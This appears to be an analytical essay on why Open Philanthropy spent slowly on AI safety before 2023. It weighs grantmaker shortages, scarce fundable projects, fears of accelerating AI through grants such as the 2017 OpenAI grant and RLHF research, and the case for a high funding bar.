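Defenders of the slow spending before 2023 say that Open Philanthropy could not simply buy more research. They usually argue that there were few good researchers and organisations to fund, and that funders had too few grantmakers to find and assess them.

These two claims are in tension, though people often treat them as one. If hardly any good projects existed, extra grantmakers would have had little to approve, whereas a lack of grantmakers could have held spending back only if good projects were going without money. Both claims can be true if they describe different years. They can also be true of the same year if the good projects were half-formed ideas that needed a grantmaker's help before anyone could fund them.

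### How many people there were to fund

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) cites Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who thought that about 30 people were doing technical AI safety research in 2017 and about 100 in 2022. It also gives estimates of 50 for 2020 and fewer than 100 for 2021. Its own count for 2022, made group by group from staff pages and publications, is much higher at 277, with a range from 99 to 558. About 55 of the 277 worked at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, which could pay them without philanthropic funding.

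The early headcounts are uncertain. The same author's update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), more than doubled the figure for 2016, from under 50 to over 100, partly by assuming that every group had always been as large as it was in 2025. One reader remembered at most 30 people in the field in 2015, and the author agreed that the new figure for that year was too high.

Even by the higher counts, the field had little room for large sums. At $300,000 each, which AI Impacts assumed for researchers at companies, employing the whole field would have cost about $9 million in 2017 and $15 million in 2020. Dickens's 3% of Moskovitz's 2015 fortune is $240 million, or $8 million a year for each researcher in 2017. Spending on that scale would have required bringing in new people. 80,000 Hours noted that this was easier in biosecurity, which could draw on an existing conventional profession,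 and that funders had taken longer to put money to use in AI safety because it had no such profession.

Organisations were even scarcer. Of the 18 groups with starting dates in the 2022 count, nine began in 2021 or 2022. The older ones are mostly companies and university groups, and MIRI is the only independent research organisation among them. The list omits groups that had closed by then and some small ones, such as Ought, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy also funded. Still, a funder looking for established technical organisations in 2019 would have found few.

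Machine learning as a whole had plenty of people. Todd put the number of researchers working on capabilities above 100,000, though the person who compiled the 2022 count thought that figure far too high. In an October 2023 Q&A about jobs at Open Philanthropy, Cotra and several colleagues explained that professors usually have their own salaries covered but must raise money for each new student, and often struggle to pay for computing and engineers. A grant could therefore enlarge an academic group if the professor wanted to work on safety. It is unclear how many did in the years before large language models.

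### The view that money was plentiful and people were not

People in effective altruism usually described the problem as a "funding overhang", meaning that donors had committed more money than the movement's people could use. 80,000 Hours illustrated it in 2021 with figures that Todd called semi-made-up. In 2015 the movement had $10 billion and 2,500 people. Employing 30% of them at $100,000 each would cost $75 million a year, while the capital could pay out $200 million a year indefinitely, leaving $125 million a year unused. On the same assumptions, the unused income had reached $775 million a year by 2021, when the movement had $50 billion and 7,500 people. Excluding the $16.5 billion that Todd attributed to FTX's founders, it would be about $445 million, still more than three times the 2015 figure.

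These sums cover every cause, but Todd thought the overhang was largest in work on the long-term future and on building the movement. The main shortage was of people who could think up large projects, run them, or judge them for a funder. He would usually have preferred one more well-suited person in such a role to a new donor giving $3 million a year, and often to one giving over $10 million.

Junior people, by contrast, outnumbered the jobs open to them. Todd estimated that the causes 80,000 Hours ranked highest offered about 240 supporting jobs a year, while perhaps 1,000 committed members of the movement were early in their careers and looking for that kind of work. There were too few leaders to create jobs for them. So the talent shortage was real, but it was mainly a shortage of leaders, and a funder who could find or train them might have put many other people to work.

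Some applicants blamed the funders. *EA is vetting-constrained*, a 2019 post by someone who knew at least five founders seeking funding, estimated that 10 to 20 young organisations could have used the movement's spare money to employ its spare people. One had approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which had postponed its decision twice, still had not made one, and admitted it lacked the capacity to review the application properly. These organisations worked in various fields, and nobody knows how good they were.

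An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that funders had already made the easiest good grants and each remaining one needed more work, so vetting was not quite the problem. The team might be inexperienced, the plan might need redirecting, or the applicant might have only a vague idea and need help finding colleagues. The grantmaker thought lowering the bar would be bad for the world but couldn't easily say why, and wanted more experienced people to assess and mentor new projects. This reply, from the middle of the disputed period, is the best argument that both fundable projects and people to judge them were scarce.

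The manager of the EA Meta Fund, which pays for building the effective altruism movement, reported instead that its first open round drew fewer applications than expected and that the staff had time to spare. They funded about a quarter of the applications and judged about half clearly too weak. A year later they were still getting only about 12 applications a round. The fund did not specialise in AI, but its experience shows that an open invitation doesn't always attract many good projects.

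### Policy grants around 2020

Open Philanthropy's more basic problem in AI policy was deciding which outcomes to aim for. Muehlhauser wrote in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) that it was hard to identify goals that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI. For instance, stricter American and European regulation might reduce the danger, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards.

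This kind of doubt makes a grant much less attractive. Muehlhauser gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of achieving roughly nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. If the grant instead has a 30% chance of achieving roughly nothing and a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 10 units, at $100,000 per unit, and the grant may no longer clear the funding bar.

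Muehlhauser also thought that relatively few people working on AI governance shared Open Philanthropy's focus on transformative AI. So the team paid for research into which goals were worth pursuing, for training, and for advice to governments. Berger and Oehlsen have since given a similar account of the whole field's early years, when "there weren't many obvious interventions". Muehlhauser gave his account in 2020, before most of the public criticism, so it is unlikely to be an excuse invented afterwards. But he describes a funder that didn't know what work to ask for, which is a different problem from asking for work and finding nobody to do it.

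### Who handled the technical grants

Cotra described the history of the technical grantmaking team from memory in October 2023. The last row of the table comes from Berger.

| Period | People responsible for technical safety grants |
|---|---|
| First years | Daniel Dewey |
| Around 2019 | Dewey and Catherine Olsson |
| About 2020 to 2021 | Nick Beckstead, managing Dewey and Olsson, with Asya Bergal half-time |
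| 2021 to late 2022 | Nobody in overall charge; Karnofsky handled larger grants and Bergal smaller ones |
| Late 2022 to late 2023 | Cotra alone |
| From about October 2023 | Cotra and Max Nadeau |
| From late 2024 | Peter Favaloro, with a new team |

Beckstead, Dewey and Olsson all left for other jobs in 2021. Cotra, until then a researcher, began making grants in October or November 2022, shortly before FTX collapsed, and almost at once had to deal full-time with researchers who had lost FTX funding. She returned to a more normal programme in late January 2023. Open Philanthropy therefore had no properly functioning technical safety programme for more than a year. Half of the groups in the 2022 count began in 2021 or 2022, so much of the field's new funding opportunities appeared during the same period.

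It would be natural to conclude that the staff shortage explains the low spending, but Cotra's figures point the other way for the earlier years. She estimated that Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million in technical grants in 2022 and a similar amount in the first nine or ten months of 2023. Both figures were considerably larger than the yearly totals for the several years before, when more people were doing the work. (The later count of the public database implies about $45 million for 2022, probably because it draws the line around technical research differently. On Cotra's figures, technical giving did not fall after 2022.)

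In its 2026 appeal for staff, Coefficient Giving said it expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. At that rate, the three and a half people of 2020 and 2021 could have moved about $100 million a year, but they moved less than a quarter of that. The comparison is rough because grantmakers in 2026 have a much larger field to fund, but that difference also suggests that before 2021 a lack of fundable projects, or a high standard for them, limited technical grants more than a lack of staff did. The $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 had already shown that a small staff could approve a large sum.

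### Cotra's statement in 2023

By the autumn of 2023, Open Philanthropy was openly turning down work. Cotra's reply to Hobbhahn's call for more safety organisations that September is the fullest account of how this happened. She called AI safety a top priority and said she could see many projects she would be excited to fund, including new organisations, academic research, training grants and renewals for existing grantees. But she said that someone who started an organisation after reading Hobbhahn's post might not easily get money.

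All three teams working on AI were "quite understaffed", and technical safety was the most understaffed. Only Cotra worked mainly on technical research grants, although the field-building team sometimes funded training. She had nobody working under her, expected one colleague to join in October, and thought it would take several months to substantially expand the team.

After the emergency grants, she had spent much of her time renewing and maintaining existing grants and assessing projects that advisers sent her. She reserved the rest for strategy, encouraging researchers to work on the most important questions, and hiring. She had chosen not to announce an open call for applications because she could not have kept up with the replies.

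The shortage also affected which kinds of grant she could consider. No senior person had had time to set a clear policy on new organisations, so she had to think each case through from scratch, which used up more of the already scarce time.

Open Philanthropy (2023) described the same problem when it advertised more than 20 jobs later that month. Its catastrophic risk teams had turned down promising opportunities because they lacked time to investigate them, and it thought it was probably misallocating tens of millions of dollars in ways that more work could have corrected. Cotra estimated that technical giving could "pretty readily double or more" with more staff.

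This is good evidence that the field received less money in 2023 because it had too few grantmakers. It is weaker evidence about earlier years, because by 2023 interest in AI risk had just surged, FTX's funding had disappeared, and many more people were asking Open Philanthropy for help. Cotra was also describing the strain of a job she had held for less than a year.

### Whether they could have hired earlier

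Critics reply that an organisation with billions of dollars chooses how many people to employ. Muehlhauser conceded part of this in the October 2023 question session with Cotra and others. He had led the policy grants since about 2019. The strategy kept changing for several years, and he was reluctant to hire people into jobs that might soon disappear. He called this "a mistake" and wished he had begun expanding the team by 2021 at the latest. By 2022 he had far more work than he had time for, and he hired three people after private searches.

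He said it had been hard, on the technical side, to find people with the right background who wanted to make grants instead of doing research. Habryka has said that many people would advise the Long-Term Future Fund or work for it ten hours a week, but very few qualified people wanted a full-time job there. Each part-time employee takes about as long to assess as a full-time one.

Open Philanthropy could have raised pay sooner. It aimed for the 75th percentile in a survey of salaries at other large foundations, and did not try to match technology or finance. By October 2023 it had recognised that safety researchers at nonprofits could earn more than its technical grantmakers, so it raised the advertised pay moderately and planned a separate scale for technical staff. If one more grantmaker was worth at least $3 million a year in donations, as Todd thought, or could move $25 million in grants,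 an extra $100,000 in salary would have been a small price. It is unclear whether higher pay would have kept Dewey or Olsson, since both had left for more direct work.

Open Philanthropy wasn't short of recruits in general. It reported that it nearly doubled its staff in 2022 and had added over 30 more people by September 2023, while Cotra was the only member of its technical safety team. It said it had held its total giving steady after 2017 partly to build up its staff. The number of programme staff across all catastrophic risks doubled between 2019 and 2022, but after four years of preparation nobody was in charge of technical safety.

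In 2024 Open Philanthropy searched for a senior person with extensive experience of technical AI safety and failed to find one. This is the best evidence that hiring was hard even for an organisation that was trying. Berger reported that its total staff grew from just over 100 to nearly 150 that year. Few people could have had such experience, because the field had been so small a few years earlier. However, Favaloro took over the grants after the search failed, and built up a new team by hiring junior grantmakers. Open Philanthropy could presumably have tried this in 2021.

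The search for grantmakers may have been too narrow. Muehlhauser wrote in 2026 that several of his best hires had come straight from university or graduate school and had moved large sums within 18 months, though a team could absorb only so many beginners before it needed more managers. The former head of an AI policy group looked up the careers of grantmakers at five AI safety funders and found none who had made grants at a foundation outside effective altruism. Grantmakers from other foundations would have needed researchers to advise them on alignment proposals, but they could have handled budgets and renewals, which took up much of Cotra's time.

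### Whether they could have created more to fund

Open Philanthropy did pay to bring more people into the field. It welcomed a second class of AI Fellows in 2019, according to its *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*. Some time after May 2020, it recommended about $2.5 million over two years for the Centre for the Governance of AI, partly to train newcomers. The largest organisation in the 2022 count of technical researchers, with about 25 people, was the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy had helped to launch six years earlier.

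Critics can use these examples too. If a grant in 2016 produced one of the field's main research groups by 2022, then groups were scarce in 2022 partly because funders had made so few grants like it. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Julian Hazell, 2026) quotes Berger describing a small grant that supports the same argument. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project by students connected with Stanford. Its first class had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The project became MATS, which now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its former students work full-time in AI safety and security.

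MATS may be a rare success, since funders tend to talk about the grants that worked. But ten more grants of that size would have cost $2.5 million, a twelfth of the OpenAI grant, and would have been worth making even if nine had failed, as long as none did serious harm. Nobody knows whether there were ten more groups of capable students to fund. The students also could not have used $25 million in 2019, so early seed grants would have done more to increase the size of the field in 2023 than to raise total spending in 2019.

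The most direct evidence that there were too few projects comes from Favaloro, who in 2024 answered a complaint that Open Philanthropy had provided surprisingly little support for technical safety. Favaloro agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had limited technical grants too much over the previous year or two, and that difficulty in hiring had caused much of the shortage. But when the staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised" at how few excellent grants they found that were ready to fund.

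If that was true after ChatGPT, when the field was several times larger, it was probably truer in 2018. But Favaloro gave no numbers and didn't describe how the staff searched. A project is "ready to fund" only once somebody has organised it, and people have little reason to do that if the funder announces no open calls. Within months of Favaloro's remark, Open Philanthropy issued its open call for technical proposals, and its wider AI safety commitments doubled in 2025. Some of the missing projects seem to have appeared once someone asked for them. This applies more to 2023 and 2024 than to earlier years, because AI models had become much more useful to study and because Beckstead had already started a request for proposals before leaving in 2021.

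### Whether others could have done the judging

A funder without enough staff can give its money to someone who has them. Open Philanthropy did this with some of its money through the Long-Term Future Fund, but that fund also had trouble hiring. The Survival and Flourishing Fund avoided this problem by taking people on for a month or two to recommend grants, which suits people who would never become full-time grantmakers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was already operating in 2019, so Open Philanthropy could have copied its method before 2023.

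Scott Alexander, who has sometimes been one of those temporary grantmakers, pressed this point in 2026 when commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He asked why Coefficient Giving needed so many specialists if a month or two of part-time judgement was enough to find good grants, and whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund was doing harm if it was not enough. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million.

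Muehlhauser replied that an organisation can want money for many reasons. It may be looking for other donors, or be able to use more money only at a return below the funding bar. Some were waiting in Coefficient Giving's queue. He also expected his new staff to spend most of their time working out what the field lacked and finding people to start it, which takes far longer than answering applications. The appeal accepts that founders are scarce but argues that grantmakers with time to search can find more.

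Hazell, who spent two and a half years making policy grants at Open Philanthropy, guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. He regularly saw proposals that might have met the bar rejected or delayed because nobody had time to assess them. His account and the appeal were both meant to encourage people to enter the profession, which gave some reason to stress the shortage. His experience also began around autumn 2023, after the period in question. He says he took the job because it was the only one in AI safety open to him and he was running out of savings.

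## The defence that grants could speed up dangerous AI

A grantmaker who has plenty of time to evaluate a promising proposal may still turn it down for fear of doing harm. In AI safety, the usual fear is that a grant will help someone build powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to learn how to control it. If many of the available grants carried this risk, spending slowly before 2023 may have been wise.

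### How a safety grant could speed up AI

Grants could speed up dangerous AI most directly by funding a company that studies safety but also builds stronger AI. Reserving the grant for safety work only partly solves the problem, because the company can then spend more of its own money on other things.

Safety research can also make AI more useful. Companies can sell a model more easily if it does what people ask, and higher sales attract investment in the next model.

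Publicity is a risk too, since warnings that AI will be enormously powerful can also persuade ambitious people that it is worth building. In a 2021 interview, Berger mentioned the scientist Michael Nielsen's view that effective altruists' worries about AI had helped create DeepMind and OpenAI. The advisers who reportedly kept their short timelines quiet in 2018 had a similar fear.

Finally, people whom a funder trains in AI safety may take jobs at AI companies and end up making models more capable.

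### The dispute over learning from human feedback

The best-known safety method that also made AI more useful is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people would rate highly.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he explained that he had expected the simple version to run into trouble eventually, because people can't always tell whether an AI's actions are good, and an AI might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But most researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in these deeper problems. He wanted to show that the basic method worked so that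 people would start fixing its flaws.

Paul Christiano was writing two months after ChatGPT came out, when critics were blaming RLHF for its success. He replied that RLHF did little for companies' profits at that stage, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. Holding it back, in his view, would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and progress would then have sped up abruptly when they realised what it could do. He made a "wild" guess that his own work at OpenAI, including some on early language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

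In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that its effect was like an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Habryka doubted that someone else would soon have done the same work, because the only other company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Christiano thought ChatGPT became a sensation because it was easy to use and few people had noticed how good language models had become. He thought a chatbot trained by imitation would have had much the same effect.

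Habryka's and Christiano's estimates were closer than their argument suggested. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made the extra $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano accepted an increase of that size. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected more of the new money to go directly towards building AGI. These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, and Habryka attributed at least half of its impact, or roughly four to eight weeks, to RLHF.

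Habryka later cited Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a test of Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. Microsoft had apparently trained Sydney without RLHF, and Habryka considered the result commercially unusable. This is some evidence against the claim, but it relies on another commenter's guess about Sydney's training.

Whether losing a few weeks matters depends on how much good the research did. Suppose an extra year to prepare would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Losing one week would then raise it by about 0.02 points, and losing 16 weeks by about 0.3 points. RLHF research was worthwhile if it lowered the chance by more than the lost time raised it, but nobody has a good way to measure that.

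Christiano thought the best argument against his work on RLHF was that it had come too early. Most of the research meant to build on RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3 and began to work only on later models. He had expected some of it to work on models about a hundred times smaller than it needed. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and studied something else meanwhile. This argument supports delaying one kind of research only because it achieved little at first, and it applies whether or not the research was dangerous.

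### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread evenly over three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that worked mostly on making AI more capable. It had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a grant that OpenAI could spend on anything. As part of the deal, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and oversaw its safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

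Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what the money bought. It wanted to work closely with a company that might build transformative AI, and thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Close ties could make safety research more respectable, create jobs for people who wanted to do it, and teach Open Philanthropy's staff about the field.

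Open Philanthropy also thought that giving OpenAI money was probably good in itself. In its published reasons, it did not consider that more money for OpenAI might lead to dangerous AI sooner.

The grant was eight times the $3.75 million that Open Philanthropy gave, also over three years, in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). One reason Open Philanthropy gave for the large sum was that, if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over it than groups that worked only on reducing the risk. Another was that planning more than ten years ahead was very hard, so being in a position to react seemed better than backing one line of research.

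Open Philanthropy was also reluctant to supply too much of any organisation's budget. OpenAI had other large donors, but most of the safety groups Open Philanthropy funded had fewer. This reluctance, which had nothing to do with speeding up AI, probably kept some grants to safety groups small.

Open Philanthropy disclosed unusually close personal ties to OpenAI. Christiano and Dario Amodei both worked there, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged that OpenAI was one of the two most important companies. That judgement has held up well, but it came partly from people who worked at OpenAI.

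### Early criticism

Critics objected to the grant at the time. Benjamin Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI mainly gained Open Philanthropy's endorsement, since the $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion its backers had promised. Others had taken the same figure as a sign that the board seat was cheap. Hoffman's concern was that someone deciding a year later how to help with AI safety would see the grant and assume that OpenAI was a good choice.

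A reader objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it hardly needed the endorsement. Another suggested that OpenAI might not actually have the promised $1 billion, which would make Open Philanthropy's $30 million more important. Hoffman replied that this would be no better, because Open Philanthropy would then be expanding an organisation whose mission increased the risk.

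The second reader seems to have been more accurate about the money. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending was roughly $32 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of that.

Still, paying for a third of a company's work doesn't speed it up by a third if other donors would have given the money instead. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a forum discussion, someone with inside knowledge (probably Moskovitz) reviewed messages from 2016, talked to Karnofsky, and concluded that OpenAI would certainly have started without the grant. They thought it would most likely have run short of money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and its move to a for-profit structure. If so, the grant may have delayed that move.

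Another participant in the discussion argued that luck plays a large part in research on more capable AI. In their extreme example, each attempt at a breakthrough costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of success. A $30 million grant would then pay for 30 attempts, giving a company with no other money a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough, but it would raise the chance only from 95% to 96% for a company that could already afford 300 attempts. The presumed insider replied that OpenAI could probably have drawn on more of the promised $1 billion if necessary, and that AI companies can raise money by reaching smaller milestones. Both points suggest that the money itself did little to speed up AI.

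### What followed at OpenAI

OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019 to raise capital. Christiano left at the start of 2021, around the time Amodei and others left and founded Anthropic. Karnofsky gave up his board seat later that year because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped start a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board, possibly on his recommendation.

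In July 2023, OpenAI promised to use 20% of its computing power for alignment over four years. One reader of *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs* took this as a sign that the grant had worked. Another pointed out that the promise seemed to cover only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, while the amount used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's computing power grew at that rate, the promised amount would be less than 0.1% of what it had in 2027.

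Control of OpenAI's board turned out to give much less power than the board's formal authority suggested. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but most of the employees wanted him back, and he soon returned. The board members most concerned about safety then lost their seats. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, says that the employees supported Altman because they had a financial interest in the for-profit company.

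### Was the grant a mistake?

The harshest criticism came in 2024, when a forum writer argued that nobody involved in recommending the grant should have any further role in AI safety decisions. The writer thought it was predictable that OpenAI would put profit ahead of safety, and also thought the grant had made OpenAI look responsible and helped it attract staff. The grant could have funded an organisation of MIRI's size for about a decade at MIRI's 2017 costs.

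Buck Shlegeris replied that the grant was never meant to speed up OpenAI. He also noted that when the board fired Altman, prediction markets showed a substantial chance that he would stay out. If he had, few of these critics would now call the board's influence disappointing.

The most enthusiastic defence came from Ryan, a commenter on *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, who wrote in 2023 that the OpenAI grant was "quite likely the best grant" Open Philanthropy had made. He thought it had bought influence at a low price and led OpenAI to take alignment more seriously. Another reader replied that even a 0.001% contribution to the race to build AI could make the grant harmful. Ryan would gladly have accepted that in exchange for a 5% increase in OpenAI's focus on alignment, although he thought the true speed-up was much larger. Over 20 years, a 0.001% speed-up is less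 than two hours, while a 0.1% speed-up, which the other reader thought would probably outweigh the benefit, is about a week.

Ryan thought the money had mattered much less than the people. He guessed that staff with effective altruist motives had sped up AI by six months to three years by working at OpenAI, although most of them would have been there without the grant. Christiano also thought that safety-minded people had done more harm by helping to train language models than by developing RLHF. But he estimated that he had sped up AI by only a few days himself, even though he thought he might be among the 100 people who had sped it up the most. At four days each, it would take about 45 people like him to reach six months, the low end of Ryan's range, so Ryan's estimate looks high unless a few staff had a much larger effect than Christiano.

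Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster AI progress was bad, all else equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also done good things, and that without it a similar company would probably have existed and cared less about the risks. The published transcript is garbled where he judges the grant, but he seems to have meant that it was one of Open Philanthropy's better ones.

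Nobody outside OpenAI can check what Karnofsky achieved on the board, because its meetings are private. Someone who was probably Moskovitz said only that Karnofsky made room for concerns about safety and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. If that was all, $30 million was a high price. In 2017, however, a board seat at a nonprofit offered the chance of much greater influence, and Open Philanthropy is easier to fault for ignoring an obvious danger than for making the grant. Some of its defenders also have a personal interest in the question. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

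### Which grants the fear counts against

The danger of speeding up AI is a strong reason to be careful about funding AI companies, but a much weaker reason to hold back from funding academic research, policy work or training. Hoffman suggested that if Open Philanthropy wanted to learn about funding safety research, it could "just try to fund its own AI safety research" instead of paying OpenAI. The writer who criticised the grant in 2024 named a safety organisation that could have used the money. Both objected to where the money went, and following their advice would not have reduced spending.

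However, some critics think the danger extends to much of the research that safety funders support. One argues that Open Philanthropy has backed methods that make today's models behave better but will fail on much more capable ones. Companies can use those methods to build more useful products, which brings dangerous AI closer without solving the underlying problem. This critic thinks the harm may be great enough to make Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding as a whole bad for the world, in which case it was fortunate that funders spent slowly.

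Christiano gives a good reason to doubt this defence as a general rule. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI, and most of them aren't trying to make it more capable. By Todd's estimates, there was about one technical safety researcher for every thousand people working on capabilities in 2022. If the average safety researcher sped up AI as much as the average capabilities researcher, the whole safety field would have contributed about 0.1% of the progress. But averages can mislead, because Christiano guessed that his own effect was a few tenths of a percent. A funder therefore has more reason to check for a few unusually risky projects than to spend less on everything. Even the critic who feared the funding was harmful wanted Open Philanthropy to spend more on theory, which is less likely to improve products.

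Policy grants don't make models more capable, though they can draw attention to AI. They can also backfire in other ways. Muehlhauser, for example, feared that strict regulation might. Training grants are riskier because nobody can stop graduates from going into capabilities work. But MATS reports that most of its former students work in AI safety and security, and a funder that fears losing people to AI companies can pay for safety jobs outside them.

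### Did the fear slow the giving?

There is little sign that the fear of speeding up dangerous AI slowed funders' spending. In its 2016 announcement, Open Philanthropy said it was not promising large sums because its staff might not find very large opportunities. A year later it made its largest AI safety grant up to then, to a company that was building stronger AI. It would not have made that grant if the fear of speeding up AI had governed its decisions.

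By 2021, Berger had noticed the worry that grants could speed up dangerous AI, but he hadn't seen the effective altruism community give it much attention. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that this worry had been holding back grants for years. When he explained in 2025 why Open Philanthropy had expanded its technical grants too slowly, he blamed hiring and disappointing results and did not mention this worry.

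The main donors' private investments suggest that they didn't think this danger ruled out funding even AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021, Moskovitz on Karnofsky's advice. Tallinn has since said that he hesitated because investing would signal approval, and that someone else declined to invest largely for that reason. He went ahead because he thought Anthropic could easily have raised the money elsewhere, and because he spends the proceeds of his AI investments on safety. The Anthropic investments were not grants, so they don't count towards either donor's spending rate.

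Tallinn has also said that people at the Survival and Flourishing Fund often debate whether a grant might do more harm than good. This is the best evidence that the fear of doing harm affects real decisions. But the fund gave away a much larger share of its main donor's wealth in 2023 than Open Philanthropy did, so funders can evidently worry about harm and still spend quickly.

No funder seems to have said publicly before 2023 that it had declined or delayed a particular AI safety grant because the grant might speed up AI. This is only weak evidence that none did, because funders rarely explain their rejections, and a funder that fears drawing attention to AI has an extra reason to keep quiet. Karnofsky did say on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Open Philanthropy was "a little bit conservative" about possible harms and tried hard to understand them before making large grants or entering a new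 field. Such checks could have slowed its giving even if it never refused a grant because of them.

Fear of harm in general did hold up some grants elsewhere. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist*, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund describes a case in which the worries apparently never came true, to illustrate how too much caution can have drawbacks or even do harm. Another manager found that donors had paid for projects because they were confident the fund would support them, when it had already rejected several. A funder that turns down a grant as too dangerous may therefore prevent less harm than it expects.

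The fear of blame may have mattered more than the fear of speeding up AI. During the 2024 argument over the OpenAI grant, one participant pointed out that people notice grants that go wrong but seldom notice good grants that nobody made. Punishing grantmakers for grants that go wrong would therefore encourage them to miss good ones. The participant, who admitted to having limited information, thought Open Philanthropy's main failing in recent years was making too few uncertain bets.

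## The defence that a high bar protected research quality

Open Philanthropy may have had a good reason for making few grants with uncertain results. A bad research grant does little more than waste money in most fields, but it may do lasting harm in a field with a few dozen people. A funder that believes this will refuse grants it could easily afford.

### What weak work can cost

The main worry is about reputation. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* says that the more neglected an area is, the more each person's actions affect its course. When it announced the article in 2018, 80,000 Hours added that early arrivals strongly influence a field's reputation and whether others join it. Dalton and Vollmer, two organisers in the effective altruism movement, gave the example that people may come to link the whole idea of AI safety with the reputation of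 the first person to talk about it.

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, published by Open Philanthropy in April 2017, Muehlhauser studied the history of how fields grow, choosing cases partly for their resemblance to AI safety in mid-2016. Two of the fields, cryonics (preserving people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them) and molecular nanotechnology, had barely grown. In both, advocates courted the public before doing much technical work and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who became their opponents. Muehlhauser thought it plausible that these feuds had stunted both fields.

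But Muehlhauser's study is at least as useful to the critics. One of its main lessons was that the obvious ways to build a field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. Funders spent roughly $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and Muehlhauser thought that they, helped by some luck, had probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics. Cryonics and nanotechnology seem to have suffered from early publicity and quarrels rather than from too many mediocre papers. That is a much stronger reason to be choosy about who speaks for a field than about which graduate students to support.

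Recent experience in AI policy supports the same conclusion. In 2025, Berger wondered whether avoidable overreach by safety advocates had contributed to the backlash against AI regulation. He thought the original version of a proposed California law had led some thoughtful and influential people to oppose it.

Weak work causes other problems. Newcomers may copy it, and competent people, who were scarce, have to check it. An organisation that achieves little is also hard to close, because its staff depend on it for their income and no donor wants to be the one who ends it. These problems are all plausible but hard to measure.

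### How a funding bar works

A funding bar is the expected value a grant must reach before a funder will make it. A funder could set the bar by comparing each grant with the good its last dollar would do, but it is easier to choose a yearly budget, rank the possible grants and fund them in order until the money runs out. The bar then rises whenever the budget shrinks or more good applicants apply, even if nobody's opinion of weak research has changed.

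A funder with an ordinary bar rejects some grants that may be good because it expects to find a better use for the money. The quality defence depends on a stronger claim, that some grants below the bar do more harm than good. A funder should refuse those even if its money would otherwise sit idle. Critics think the money was sitting idle, so defending an ordinary bar only repeats the case for saving money.

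How much a funder loses by lowering its bar depends on how quickly quality falls. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* argues that the top grants are far better than the marginal ones, even when judged in advance. In *The grant decision boundary*, a list of close decisions at the Long-Term Future Fund, the fund's managers expected extra money to pay for projects about as good as, or slightly worse than, those they had narrowly accepted. Both can be right if quality falls steeply at the top of the ranking and slowly near the bar. Then a slightly lower bar would mostly let in grants that do a little less good per dollar than those just above it.

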